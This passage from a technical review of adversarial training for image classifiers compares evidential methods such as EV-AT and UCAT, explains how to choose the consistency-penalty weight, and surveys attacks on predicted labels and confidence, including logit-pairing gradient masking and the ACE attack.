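- On CIFAR-100 with the large network, EV-AT had an average AUGRC of 0.1740 and improved KL 0.1764. With basic augmentation, improved KL was better on both measures and kept 30.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, while EV-AT kept 27.8%.
- With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training had a better AUGRC than EV-AT under two of the four augmentations, though EV-AT was always more accurate.
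- On TinyImageNet, EV-AT raised clean accuracy by about three points over improved KL and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 1 point.

EV-AT outperformed improved KL more clearly when both training and testing limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation. Its accuracy was 82.96%, against 81.37% for improved KL, and its AUGRC was 0.0249, against 0.0356.

#### A common uncertainty score

Sournac and colleagues define their uncertainty score as predictive entropy, the entropy of the average probabilities. When they rescored every method with predictive entropy in a supplementary test, only EV-AT's results on clean images changed. With Cutout, an augmentation that hides part of each image, its AUGRC rose from 0.0264 to 0.0285. EV-AT's main results therefore appear to use a different score.

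The supplementary test also replaced AutoAttack with a 100-step PGD attack. The table gives AUGRC with the common score.

| Method | Cutout, clean | Cutout, PGD | AugMix, clean | AugMix, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES + WP | 0.0357 | 0.1341 | 0.0390 | 0.1328 |
| EV-AT | 0.0285 | 0.1314 | 0.0300 | 0.1316 |

EV-AT is still ahead in every column, but its lead on attacked images almost disappears. With AugMix, its lead under PGD is 0.0012, and the TRADES result has a standard deviation of 0.019 across seeds. With Cutout, its reported lead under AutoAttack is 0.0075.

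Both methods have a worse AUGRC under PGD than under AutoAttack, although PGD causes fewer errors. EV-AT's average accuracy of about 60% and AUGRC of 0.1314 under PGD imply an AUROC of roughly 0.78, compared with the reported 0.96 under AutoAttack. A likely reason is that PGD continues to raise the cross-entropy after the label has changed, which makes the wrong answer more confident, whereas AutoAttack only has to change the label. EV-AT's uncertainty is evidently much less useful against confident errors than the main results suggest.

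#### Which part of the method helps

The ablations use AugMix, so the fair comparison is with rivals trained on the same augmentation.

| Method | Weight perturbation | Accuracy (%) | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | No | 67.78 | 0.0793 |
| TRADES | No | 65.88 | 0.0985 |
| TRADES-EMFF | No | 67.07 | 0.0938 |
| EV-AT | No | 68.46 | 0.0821 |
| Adversarial training | Yes | 67.09 | 0.0841 |
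| TRADES | Yes | 68.50 | 0.0845 |
| Improved KL | Yes | 69.11 | 0.0846 |
| EV-AT with cross-entropy as its clean loss | Yes | 69.56 | 0.0788 |
| EV-AT | Yes | 71.51 | 0.0667 |

Without weight perturbation, EV-AT is 0.68 points more accurate than plain adversarial training but has a worse AUGRC. It clearly beats TRADES, although TRADES was unstable here, with a standard deviation of almost eight points under AutoAttack. Weight perturbation adds three points to EV-AT's accuracy and lowers its AUGRC by 0.0154, but it makes plain adversarial training worse on both measures. The full method's advantage therefore depends on combining the evidential loss, the penalty and weight perturbation.

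Changing the clean loss helps more than changing what the penalty compares. Switching from improved KL to EV-AT with cross-entropy lowers AUGRC by 0.0058. Replacing the cross-entropy with the evidential loss lowers it by another 0.0121 and accounts for 1.95 points of the 2.40-point gain in accuracy.

In separate versions, Sournac and colleagues aligned the parameters α and the average probabilities instead of their logarithms. Accuracy fell to 67.32% and 64.64% respectively, and AUGRC rose above 0.10 for both. The version that aligned probabilities had 91.66% accuracy on clean images and 37.63% under AutoAttack, as one would expect if the penalty had too little weight. The logarithms span a much wider range than the probabilities, so the same β has a different effect on each. The sweep of β covers only the logarithmic version.

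Removing the penalty altogether cut average accuracy to 20.11%. That comparison is hard to interpret because accuracy on clean images also fell, to 39.25%, far below what ordinary training achieves on CIFAR-10. Something besides the loss of adversarial protection must have gone wrong in that run.

### How alignment can make attacked errors more uncertain

The goals of these methods seem to conflict. The methods train the model to give x′ the same output as x, including the same uncertainty, yet they are also supposed to make the model more uncertain about its errors on attacked inputs than about its correct answers. Sournac and colleagues illustrate their method by showing attacked images moving into a region of high entropy, but no part of the loss rewards higher entropy on x′.

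The explanation is that if training has kept the outputs on x and x′ close, attacks can flip only images that were nearly tied to begin with, and the resulting errors are about as uncertain as the answers on the clean images. Suppose the animal classifier gives one photograph of a cat the parameters (40, 4, 4) and a blurrier one (12, 11, 1). A small perturbation could change the second to (11, 12, 1), which changes the answer to "dog". Its entropy is 0.84 before and after, so a system with an entropy threshold of 0.6 declines both versions. The first photograph has an entropy of 0.57, so the system answers, but flipping that answer would require a ρ of at least 1.15, because "cat" has ten times the parameter of "dog".

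The stability lemma's assumption makes this exact. If no ηₖ moves by more than ρ, the ratio between two parameters changes by at most a factor of e^(2ρ). A wrong class that starts behind the right one can therefore finish ahead by no more than that factor. Its probability is at most

e^(2ρ) / (1 + e^(2ρ))

which is 0.60 for ρ = 0.2 and 0.88 for ρ = 1. Strong alignment rules out confident errors on images that the model originally classified correctly.

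The argument doesn't apply to images the model already misclassifies, because alignment preserves those errors too. In EV-AT, the term that discourages evidence for wrong classes counteracts these errors, which may be why the evidential loss improved the ranking so much. UCAT has no such term and relies on cross-entropy on the perturbed image.

The argument also doesn't depend on evidence. It uses only the ratios between parameters, which softmax probabilities also provide, so it applies to TRADES too. It is therefore a reason to expect useful uncertainty from consistency penalties in general, but it doesn't explain why EV-AT ranked its answers better than TRADES did.

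### Attacks on Dirichlet models

A Dirichlet output offers little protection without robust training. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested four kinds of Dirichlet model on images and on tables of sensor and image measurements. They measured uncertainty by differential entropy, which describes how spread out the Dirichlet distribution itself is, and limited the Euclidean size of the perturbations.

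They first attacked the predicted label and tested whether uncertainty could distinguish attacked images from clean ones. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 0.50 for a random score when the two groups are equally large. On CIFAR-10, the four models scored between 0.42 and 0.57 at a perturbation size of 0.5. At a size of 4, two of them scored 0.31, almost the lowest possible value, because nearly every attacked image looked more certain than nearly every clean one. This is a more extreme form of the failure that UCAT's developers later found in CLIP.

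The same measure for telling right answers from wrong ones was between 0.93 and 0.99 without an attack, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.38 under an attack of size 0.5. This drop overstates the damage to the ranking, because the score also falls when right answers become rare.

Kopetzki and colleagues then attacked the uncertainty estimates directly. They tested whether models trained on CIFAR-10 could identify images of house numbers from SVHN as unfamiliar. At an attack size of 0.5, one model's score fell from 0.82 to 0.22 when the attack made CIFAR-10 images look unfamiliar, and to 0.23 when it made house numbers look familiar.

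Adversarial training did not solve this. The researchers added perturbed images to the training data, then used randomised smoothing to count the images that a model correctly classified as familiar or unfamiliar, with a guarantee that small changes to the image would not alter the result. One evidential model, trained with attacks on the label, met this standard for 84.2% of the familiar images but only 8.4% of the unfamiliar ones. At a lower noise level, the same kind of model met it for 29.4% of the familiar images and 96.6% of the unfamiliar ones. Training with random noise gave more balanced results, such as 56.6% and 74.4%, but no setting did equally well on both. Training with label attacks made the predicted classes more robust but did not make attacked images easier to detect.

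None of these models had a penalty that aligned the evidence on x and x′, so the results don't refute UCAT or EV-AT. They do show that both methods still need to be tested against attacks that raise or lower the evidence without changing the predicted label. The published evaluations use only attacks that try to change the label. Attacks on the evidence are a particular concern for EV-AT because its penalty does not change when all the parameters shrink together.

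### Whether learned evidence means anything

A more basic objection is that training labels may not determine how much evidence a model should report. Sournac and colleagues acknowledge theoretical work showing that cross-entropy favours the true class probabilities, but that no loss gives a similar guarantee for a distribution over probabilities. The amount of evidence may therefore not reflect the model's real uncertainty. They reply that scores based on it often rank predictions well in practice, which is enough for selective prediction.

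Each training photograph has one label. In the small example, if that label is "cat", the loss −ln(α_y/S) is 0.182 for both (40, 4, 4) and (10, 1, 1), so it doesn't favour either amount of evidence. The expected negative log-likelihood is slightly lower with more evidence, at 0.184 for the first and 0.191 for the second. If the correct label is "dog", the values are 2.60 and 3.02, so this loss is again lower with more evidence, even though the evidence supports a wrong answer. For any fixed set of average probabilities, it falls as evidence grows. Only the additional term favours less evidence, so its form and weight largely determine how much evidence the model reports.

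A good ranking can survive this problem, because multiplying every image's evidence by ten leaves the order of the images unchanged, but the evidence total has no fixed meaning. A total of 48 does not show that the model has seen the equivalent of 48 similar photographs, and a threshold chosen for one model has no particular meaning for another. Anyone using evidence to decide when a system should answer has to set the threshold on labelled data, just as with ordinary confidence, and check it again on perturbed inputs.

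## Setting the weight between the task loss and the penalty

The weight λ determines how much accuracy on clean inputs training may give up to make outputs change less under perturbation. The task loss is cross-entropy on the clean input x, and the penalty is KL(p‖p′), where p and p′ are the model's predicted distributions for x and its perturbed copy. Suppose two models classify photographs as cats or dogs. Model A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean photograph and 0.6 on its perturbed copy, while Model B gives it 0.7 on both.

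| | Cross-entropy | KL | Loss at λ = 0.5 | Loss at λ = 1 | Loss at λ = 2 | Loss at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| Model B | 0.357 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The two losses are equal at λ ≈ 1.11. Model A has the lower loss when λ is smaller, and the flatter model B has the lower loss when λ is larger. B is also better on the perturbed photograph, but its confidence on clean photographs may be wrong. If both models classify 90% of such clean photographs correctly, A is calibrated on them and B is underconfident by 0.2. The choice of λ therefore affects calibration as well as accuracy, and this loss does not measure calibration.

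### The constant prediction

A model that gives both classes 0.5 for every photograph has no penalty. Its cross-entropy is 0.693, so its loss is lower than A's once λ passes 2.6. But its loss is never lower than that of B, which also has no penalty and predicts the label better. As long as the network can learn a feature that predicts the label and survives the perturbation, a constant prediction is not the best solution.

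Even without such a feature, the lowest loss isn't quite at the constant prediction. Suppose an attack can always swap the two probabilities on a photograph. If the correct class has probability p on the clean copy, the loss is

−ln p + λ (2p − 1) ln(p/(1 − p))

The total loss is lowest at p = 0.60 for λ = 1, at 0.52 for λ = 6 and at 0.502 for λ = 60. Just above 0.5, the cross-entropy falls in proportion to the distance from 0.5, while the penalty grows with the square of that distance, so a small enough step above 0.5 always lowers the total loss. The model therefore still classifies the clean photograph correctly, but its confidence nearly disappears as λ grows. A very large weight can thus ruin confidence before it reduces clean accuracy.

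That argument concerns the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. An untrained network typically gives nearly uniform outputs for every input, so it starts close to the constant prediction, and a heavily weighted penalty can keep it there. Laine and Aila's networks got stuck this way when the weight rose too fast.

### Why weights from different papers are not comparable

Different penalties can have very different values for the same pair of outputs. The table uses the cat photograph from the first numerical example, with clean probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and perturbed probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The clean logits are 2.0, 0.75 and 0.05, and the perturbed ones are 0, 2.89 and 0. The last column gives the weight at which each penalty adds as much to the loss as KL does at λ = 6.

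| Penalty | Value | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, clean first | 1.62 | 6 |
| The same, with all logits divided by a temperature of 4 | 0.098 | 99 |
| Squared difference in probabilities, averaged over the classes | 0.305 | 32 |
| Squared difference in logits, summed over the classes | 8.6 | 1.1 |

Averaging the penalty over classes instead of summing it divides the penalty by the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the penalty's weight must be 1,000 times as large to have the same effect.

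Published weights vary accordingly. Zhang and colleagues used 1 or 6 for TRADES. *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness* (Li and Spratling, 2025) penalises squared differences between logits and uses a weight of 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Sournac and colleagues use 6 for TRADES but 20 for both improved KL and EV-AT, with a temperature of 4. If the penalty were ordinary KL, the weight of 20 would penalise less than the 6 used for TRADES, because the temperature shrinks the penalty about sixteenfold in the example. This comparison is rough because improved KL also contains weights of its own.

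UCAT, the method for CLIP, uses by far the largest weight. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* sets the weight λ to 10⁵/β, where β is the constant 2/e^0.07, so λ is about 53,600. At that weight, an unweighted penalty of 0.00002 adds about 1 to the loss. In the earlier example, where an attack reduced the Dirichlet parameters from (40, 4, 4) to (10, 1, 1), the penalty would add about 105,000. Either the code scales the penalty down before applying the weight, or the penalty is far larger than the cross-entropy.

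The paper divides by β to keep λ stable when the temperature τ′ changes. But as τ′ goes from 0.01 to 0.10, λ rises only from 50,500 to 55,300, while the published formula reduces the Dirichlet parameter for a cosine of 0.30 from about 10⁵⁶ to 440,000. The adjustment is too small to offset that drop. A value of 10⁵⁶ also exceeds the range of the single-precision arithmetic common in deep learning, so the code may not follow the formula exactly.

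### Gradients

Two terms can add equally to the loss and still have unequal effects, because training follows their gradients. On the clean photograph, the cross-entropy pushes the gap between Model A's two logits up with a gradient of magnitude 0.10, and the KL penalty pushes it down with a gradient of magnitude 0.16λ. The penalty therefore starts to lower confidence on the clean photograph at λ ≈ 0.62, well below the value at which Model B has the lower loss. In a real network, the clean and perturbed outputs share the same weights, so the net effect also depends on the penalty's gradient with respect to the perturbed output.

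If the gradients of the task loss and the penalty point in partly opposite directions, a step that lowers the total loss can raise the task loss. For small steps along the combined gradient, this happens when

λ > |g| / (|h| × (−cos))

where g is the gradient of the task loss, h is the gradient of the penalty, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which must be negative. With lengths of 2 and 1 and a cosine of −0.5, the limit is 4. One way round the conflict is to remove the part of h that opposes g before each step. That protects the task loss but weakens the penalty on exactly the updates where accuracy and steadiness conflict.

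### What happens as the weight increases

Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights and tested it with a 20-step PGD attack. The last column shows how many points of robust accuracy the network gained for each point of clean accuracy it lost, compared with the row above.

| Weight | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Points gained per point lost |
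|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 0.3 |

The best weight depends on how common attacks are. If half of the inputs are attacked, a weight of 3 gives the highest overall accuracy of those tested, just ahead of 2. The best weight is 0.1 if a tenth are attacked and 5 if nine tenths are. The choice matters much less on MNIST, where increasing the weight from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

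Zhang and colleagues say their method is not very sensitive to the weight and recommend values between 1 and 10. Their later experiments used 6, which lies outside the range in this sweep. That value has since become a default, and *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) calls it "a widely used setting for TRADES". Because the default comes from one network and dataset, a sweep is still needed, though 6 is a reasonable place to start it.

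Robust accuracy was still rising at a weight of 5, but it cannot exceed clean accuracy, and both fall towards 10% on a balanced ten-class dataset as the outputs approach a constant prediction. A constant prediction on such a dataset has an AUGRC of 0.45, compared with 0.11 for EV-AT under AutoAttack.

When Sournac and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty in EV-AT, accuracy under AutoAttack and AUGRC both improved up to a moderate weight and got worse when the weight was too large. At the moderate weight, EV-AT beat improved KL on both measures.

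EV-AT has a second weight, on the term that discourages evidence for wrong classes. Increasing this weight improved the uncertainty estimates on clean and corrupted images, but accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at intermediate values. The best value of one weight may depend on the other, so the two need to be tuned together.

For UCAT, the sweep covered five values of λ from about 5,400 to 536,000. The paper reports that performance was stable across much of this range and that the default value gave the best balance of clean and robust accuracy. These accuracies are averages over the same 16 datasets as the main comparison, where UCAT led the next-best method by only 0.06 points under AutoAttack. Tuning λ on the test datasets could by itself produce a lead that small.

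Other penalties show a similar trade-off, though the numbers differ:

- *D2R* has two penalty weights, α and β. Raising α from 20 to 30 with β at 1 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.52% to 53.87% and reduced clean accuracy from 86.48% to 85.87%, although the paper's text describes both as rising. Raising β from 1 to 20 changed each by less than 0.2 points, so a twentyfold increase in a weight can have almost no effect.
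- Li and Spratling tried weights from 0.005 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was highest at 0.01 (86.68%) and accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.1 (56.54%). The best robust result was at the end of the range, so an even larger weight might have done better.

The best weight can also change with the data. In Li and Spratling's search, it was 0.1 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but 0.01 on TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images.

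### Raising the weight during training

A consistency penalty can only preserve what the model already predicts, and early in training those predictions are poor. Many methods therefore start with a small weight and increase it, for instance with

λ(t) = λ_max × min(1, t/T)

where t is the current training step and T is the length of the ramp. Do and colleagues give each of their penalties its own ramp. In EV-AT, the weight on evidence for wrong classes grows linearly to 0.1 at a rate of 0.002. If that rate is per epoch (one pass through the training data), the ramp takes 50 of the 200 epochs.

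Li and Spratling use a sharper schedule, keeping λ at zero until the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, first drops halfway through training. Applying the full penalty at the initial rate of 0.1 reduced both clean and robust accuracy. On SVHN, where the initial rate was ten times smaller, they used the penalty from the start. A ramp that works with one learning-rate schedule may therefore be too fast for another.

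### Different weights for different examples

A single λ gives the same weight to the penalty on an image whose predicted label an attacker can easily change as on one whose label withstands any small change. Li and Spratling argue that this lets adversarial training lower its average loss by doing worse on some images. In an adversarially trained network, an attack within the budget could change the predicted label of about 20% of the training images, while about half of the images kept their label even at twice the budget.

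To test whether this unevenness matters, they fine-tuned a trained network with a penalty on only the tenth of each batch whose loss rose most under attack. The share of training images whose loss rose by at least 1 fell from 12.38% to 0.14%, and robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack rose from 51.78% to 55.95%.

Their full method, ISEAT, ranks the m images in a batch by vulnerability, with rank 0 for the most vulnerable, and multiplies each image's penalty by

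w = 1 − rank/m

The weights run from 1 down to 1/m. Ranking keeps their average constant even as the whole batch becomes less vulnerable, so the penalty does not weaken during training. The next table compares ways of distributing the penalty on CIFAR-10.

| Penalty on squared logit differences | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training) | 85.90 | 53.42 |
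| Same weight for every image | 85.15 | 56.20 |
| Only the most vulnerable tenth | 85.53 | 56.36 |
| Weight by rank | 85.63 | 56.46 |

The last three rows also perturb the network's weights during training. Ranking improves robust accuracy by only 0.26 points over a uniform weight, and the standard deviations across runs are 0.14 and 0.19. Ranking also halves the average penalty weight, so the small improvement in clean accuracy may come from the lighter penalty. A fair test would retune λ separately for each row.

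Giving more weight to easily attacked images can make a model less robust. GAIRAT, an earlier method, gives more weight to images for which an attack needs fewer steps to change the model's prediction, but it applies this weight to the adversarial loss itself. In Li and Spratling's comparison, GAIRAT had 40.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, 13 percentage points below plain adversarial training.

Wang and colleagues report that some earlier methods increase the weight of examples near the decision boundary, while others reduce their weight or perturbation. They found that robustness barely depends on how strongly the most easily flipped images are attacked, but that weakening the attack on the other images did serious harm. Li and Spratling kept the attack the same and added a penalty on the images whose loss rose most, so their result may differ from Wang and colleagues' first finding without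 contradicting it.

There is still little evidence that per-example weights make a model's confidence more trustworthy. Li and Spratling report accuracy and robustness, but not calibration or selective prediction. Giving fragile images more weight could reduce overconfidence where Qin and colleagues found most of it, but it could also make a model needlessly unsure about images it classifies correctly.

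### How the selection criterion can mislead

Choosing the weight by clean accuracy favours a weak penalty. In the TRADES sweep, it would select 0.1, the least robust setting. Choosing by accuracy under a weak attack has a similar bias. With a larger network, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 56.61% for a weight of 6 and 49.14% for a weight of 1. Under the C&W attack, as Zhang and colleagues configured it, a weight of 1 did better, with 84.03% against 81.24%. Both C&W results are within five points of the same model's clean accuracy, so the attack rarely succeeded and the ranking mostly reflected clean accuracy.

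Evaluating with an attack like the one used in training can also hide important differences between weights. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) varied the weight of its penalty from 1 to 5. Accuracy under 20-step PGD hardly changed, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose and then fell as the weight increased.

The sweep of UCAT's temperature, τ′, shows the effect of using test data that are too narrow. Changing τ′ also rescales the penalty, so the sweep partly varies the weight too. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the harmonic mean of the two 16-dataset averages.

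| τ′ | Clean, 16 datasets | AutoAttack, training dataset | AutoAttack, 16 datasets | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44.98 | 45.98 | 28.89 | 35.18 |
| 0.03 | 44.01 | 46.30 | 28.50 | 34.60 |
| 0.05 | 46.65 | 48.48 | 29.77 | 36.35 |
| 0.07 | 54.17 | 45.80 | 30.58 | 39.09 |
| 0.09 | 55.25 | 38.58 | 28.94 | 37.99 |
| 0.10 | 55.18 | 37.64 | 27.88 | 37.04 |

Choosing the weight by clean accuracy gives 0.09. Choosing it by accuracy under attack on TinyImageNet, the training dataset, gives 0.05. Compared with 0.07, a weight of 0.05 lowers average clean accuracy by 7.5 points and also slightly lowers average accuracy under attack.

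Replacing the attack with a natural shift is not enough. The version of EV-AT that aligns class probabilities does better than the standard version on both clean and corrupted images. Its penalty probably has too little effect at the shared weight.

| What the penalty aligns | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Corrupted AUGRC | AutoAttack AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
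| Logarithms of the parameters | 86.88 | 80.75 | 56.15 | 0.0468 | 0.1062 |
| Class probabilities | 91.66 | 84.67 | 37.63 | 0.0292 | 0.1963 |

The second version has the higher AUROC under AutoAttack, 0.993 against 0.959. Its uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones very well, but the model gives far more wrong answers, so anyone choosing by AUROC alone would pick the less robust version.

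### A procedure for choosing the weight

1. Fix the exact form of the penalty, including its direction, averaging, temperature and any stop-gradient. Changing any of these later means choosing λ again.
2. Measure both loss terms and the lengths of their gradients at the start of training, over several batches. In a new network the penalty is close to zero at first, so measure again after a few hundred steps with λ = 0. A pretrained model such as CLIP gives useful values immediately.
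3. Divide the length of the task gradient by that of the penalty gradient to get a central value for λ. If the lengths are 2.0 and 0.05, this value is 40.
4. Try zero and a logarithmic grid around the central value, such as 0.4, 1.2, 4, 12, 40, 120 and 400. If the best result is at either end, extend the grid.
5. Use the same ramp for every value, and check that the task loss keeps falling as the weight increases.
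6. Evaluate each model on validation data kept out of training, in clean form, under a strong attack, and under at least one shift not used in training, such as blur or an attack with a different kind of limit.
7. Set a minimum clean accuracy, then compare AUGRC and ECE on the perturbed and shifted data alongside accuracy. Repeat the best two or three settings with new random seeds, and prefer the smaller weight if the difference is within the variation between seeds.

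A shift used for validation is no longer unseen, so the final test needs a different one. The final test also needs data that wasn't used to choose when to stop training. Li and Spratling saved the version of each model with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set, which makes the reported robustness somewhat optimistic.

Sournac and colleagues report that EV-AT with the large network takes about 363 seconds per epoch, or 20 hours for a 200-epoch run. A full sweep of seven weights with three seeds each would take nearly 18 days on the same hardware. Running each weight with one seed, then repeating only the three best with two more seeds, would take about 11 days.

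## Testing whether the penalty has made uncertainty robust

A model chosen by the weight search can score well even if the penalty hasn't helped. The penalty may have made the test attack fail without removing the errors the attack was meant to find. Even if the labels are robust, an attacker may be able to change the confidence alone. Plain adversarial training might also have done as well.

### Adversarial logit pairing

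Weak attacks should be ruled out first, because they can make every later measurement look better than it is. The best-known example is a consistency penalty. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used the loss

L = cross-entropy on x and x′ + λ × squared distance between the logits of x and x′

Adversarial training gives x and x′ the same label, but its loss does not reflect that x′ is closer to x than to other images of that class. The penalty was meant to add this information. Kannan and colleagues trained on ImageNet with 53 graphics processors for about six days, then tested with targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class, using a budget of 16/255 and at most 10 steps. Accuracy under these attacks was 3.9% with adversarial training alone and 27.9% with the penalty added. The gains were modest on smaller datasets, from 93.2% to 96.4% on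 MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN.

In one control experiment, Kannan and colleagues trained only on clean images and penalised the distance between the logits of two randomly chosen images, usually from different classes. To their surprise, this "clean logit pairing" also made models highly robust to PGD on MNIST and SVHN. This result gave a reason for suspicion, because there is no obvious reason why making the outputs for a 3 and an 8 more alike would protect against an attack on either. They suspected that the penalty worked by shrinking the logits, so they also tried penalising the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing, and found that it worked even better on MNIST.

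Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. They raised the number of steps in the original evaluation code from 20 to 100, which lowered accuracy significantly, and then ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps.

| Attack on ImageNet images, budget 16/255 | Accuracy (%) |
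|---|---|
| Targeted, at most 10 steps (original paper) | 27.9 |
| Targeted, up to 1,000 steps | 0.6 |
| Any wrong class, up to 1,000 steps | 0.1 |

The longer targeted attack produced the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. The first row may describe a different network from the other two, because Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figure came from unreleased models. So the comparison shows that the released model was not robust, but it does not measure exactly how much the original figure was inflated.

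### How a penalty can hide gradients

A consistency penalty depends only on the x′ that the search returns, not on every image within the budget. Training can therefore lower the penalty either by making the outputs steady for every image within the budget or by reshaping the loss around the original image so that the search stops at an x′ where the penalty is low.

Suppose that, as a photograph of a cat changes in some direction, the loss rises until the change reaches 2/255, falls until 5/255, then rises steeply until the label becomes "dog" at 7/255. A search that starts near the photograph and takes small steps climbs to 2/255 and stays there, because the gradient on either side points back to that peak. The penalty at 2/255 is small, so training does not correct the error at 7/255. A search that started beyond 5/255 would find that error easily.

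Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and sometimes found this kind of bumpy surface in the logit-paired model, with a lower loss close to the image. Attacks generally needed more steps against it than against an ordinary network, but at 16/255 the accuracy of both networks was roughly zero.

Shrinking the logits also lowers this penalty without fixing any errors. In the first cat example, the squared distance between the clean and perturbed logits was 8.6. Dividing all the logits by ten reduces it to 0.086, but the model still labels the perturbed photograph "dog".

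Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, gave a fairer comparison by running weak and strong attacks on the same networks. They first used the usual PGD settings, then more and larger steps from 10,000 random starting points on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 of the pixel range on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives percentage accuracy.

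| Training | MNIST, usual attack | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, usual attack | CIFAR-10, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, half of each batch | 95.6 | 88.2 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2 | 89.9 | 21.8 | 10.5 |
| Adversarial training, whole batch | 95.2 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
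| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6 | 85.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 |

Adversarial logit pairing improved on adversarial training in all four comparisons under the usual attack, but in only two under the strongest attack. The gains in those two were 1.7 and 3.2 points, which are not large given that the tests used 1,000 images and an accuracy near 88% therefore has a standard error of about one point. Squeezing and clean pairing had almost no real robustness without adversarial training.

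On TinyImageNet, the accuracy of the model released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Adding the penalty to adversarial training on half of each batch raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5%. When the whole batch was adversarial, the penalty raised this accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. The penalty may therefore help somewhat, but much less than one would expect from the original ImageNet result.

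The number of random starts matters because some errors are rare. If one start in 1,000 leads to a harmful x′, a single run almost always misses it, 100 runs find it about 10% of the time, and 10,000 runs almost always find it. An attack that needs no gradients is not a sufficient check either. Mosbach and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss from the model's outputs. The logit-squeezed MNIST model kept 54.1% accuracy under SPSA, but only 5.0% under PGD with many starts.

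A sound test increases the number of attack steps until accuracy stops falling, tries several step sizes and many starting points, and includes images perturbed for a different network. Those images showed that the entropy-only models of Jin and colleagues were less robust than they had seemed. AutoAttack automates part of this testing, but a penalty that changes the loss surface also requires longer attacks. The same precautions apply to attacks on confidence, since most of them also follow gradients.

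### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker may be able to change a classifier's confidence even when its labels are robust. Suppose the animal classifier labels one photograph correctly with confidence 0.70 and another wrongly with confidence 0.50. With a threshold of 0.60, the system answers only for the first. If an attacker lowers the first confidence to 0.55 and raises the second to 0.65, the system withholds the correct label and gives the wrong one. A test of robust accuracy would not detect this attack, because neither label has changed.

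*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced an attack of this kind, called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation). ACE lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, and it shrinks any perturbation that would change the predicted label. Because the image doesn't have to cross a decision boundary, ACE needs much smaller perturbations than an ordinary attack. The damage also accumulates gradually, because the confidence ranking gets worse each time a wrong answer moves above a right one.

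Under the strongest version of ACE that Galil and El-Yaniv tested on ImageNet, about 20% of EfficientNet's most confident predictions were wrong. ACE also worked against deep ensembles, averages of repeated predictions with parts of the network randomly switched off, and SelectiveNet, a network trained to decide when to answer. The attacker doesn't need access to the target's internal workings, because perturbations computed on other networks can transfer to it. ACE requires the true labels, which makes it harder to use on a large scale, but this isn't a problem in a test, where the labels are known.

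*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes two attacks that need no true labels. An over-confidence attack lowers the model's uncertainty on every input, so that a system accepts cases it should have sent to a person. An under-confidence attack raises uncertainty, which can overload the people who handle the cases the system declines. The experiments covered only the over-confidence attack, which changed uncertainty more than attacks that also tried to change the label.

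In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma (2024) studied both of these attacks and two others. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, as ACE does. A random confidence attack gives each input a random target, which does less damage but leaves a more natural-looking spread of confidences. The attacks seriously distorted the confidence of both convolutional and attention-based networks after a small number of queries.

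To see how the attacks differ, suppose a two-class model is right 80% of the time and an attacker can set its confidence anywhere between 0.5 and 1 without changing any predicted label.

| Attack | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | ECE | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-confidence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Under-confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

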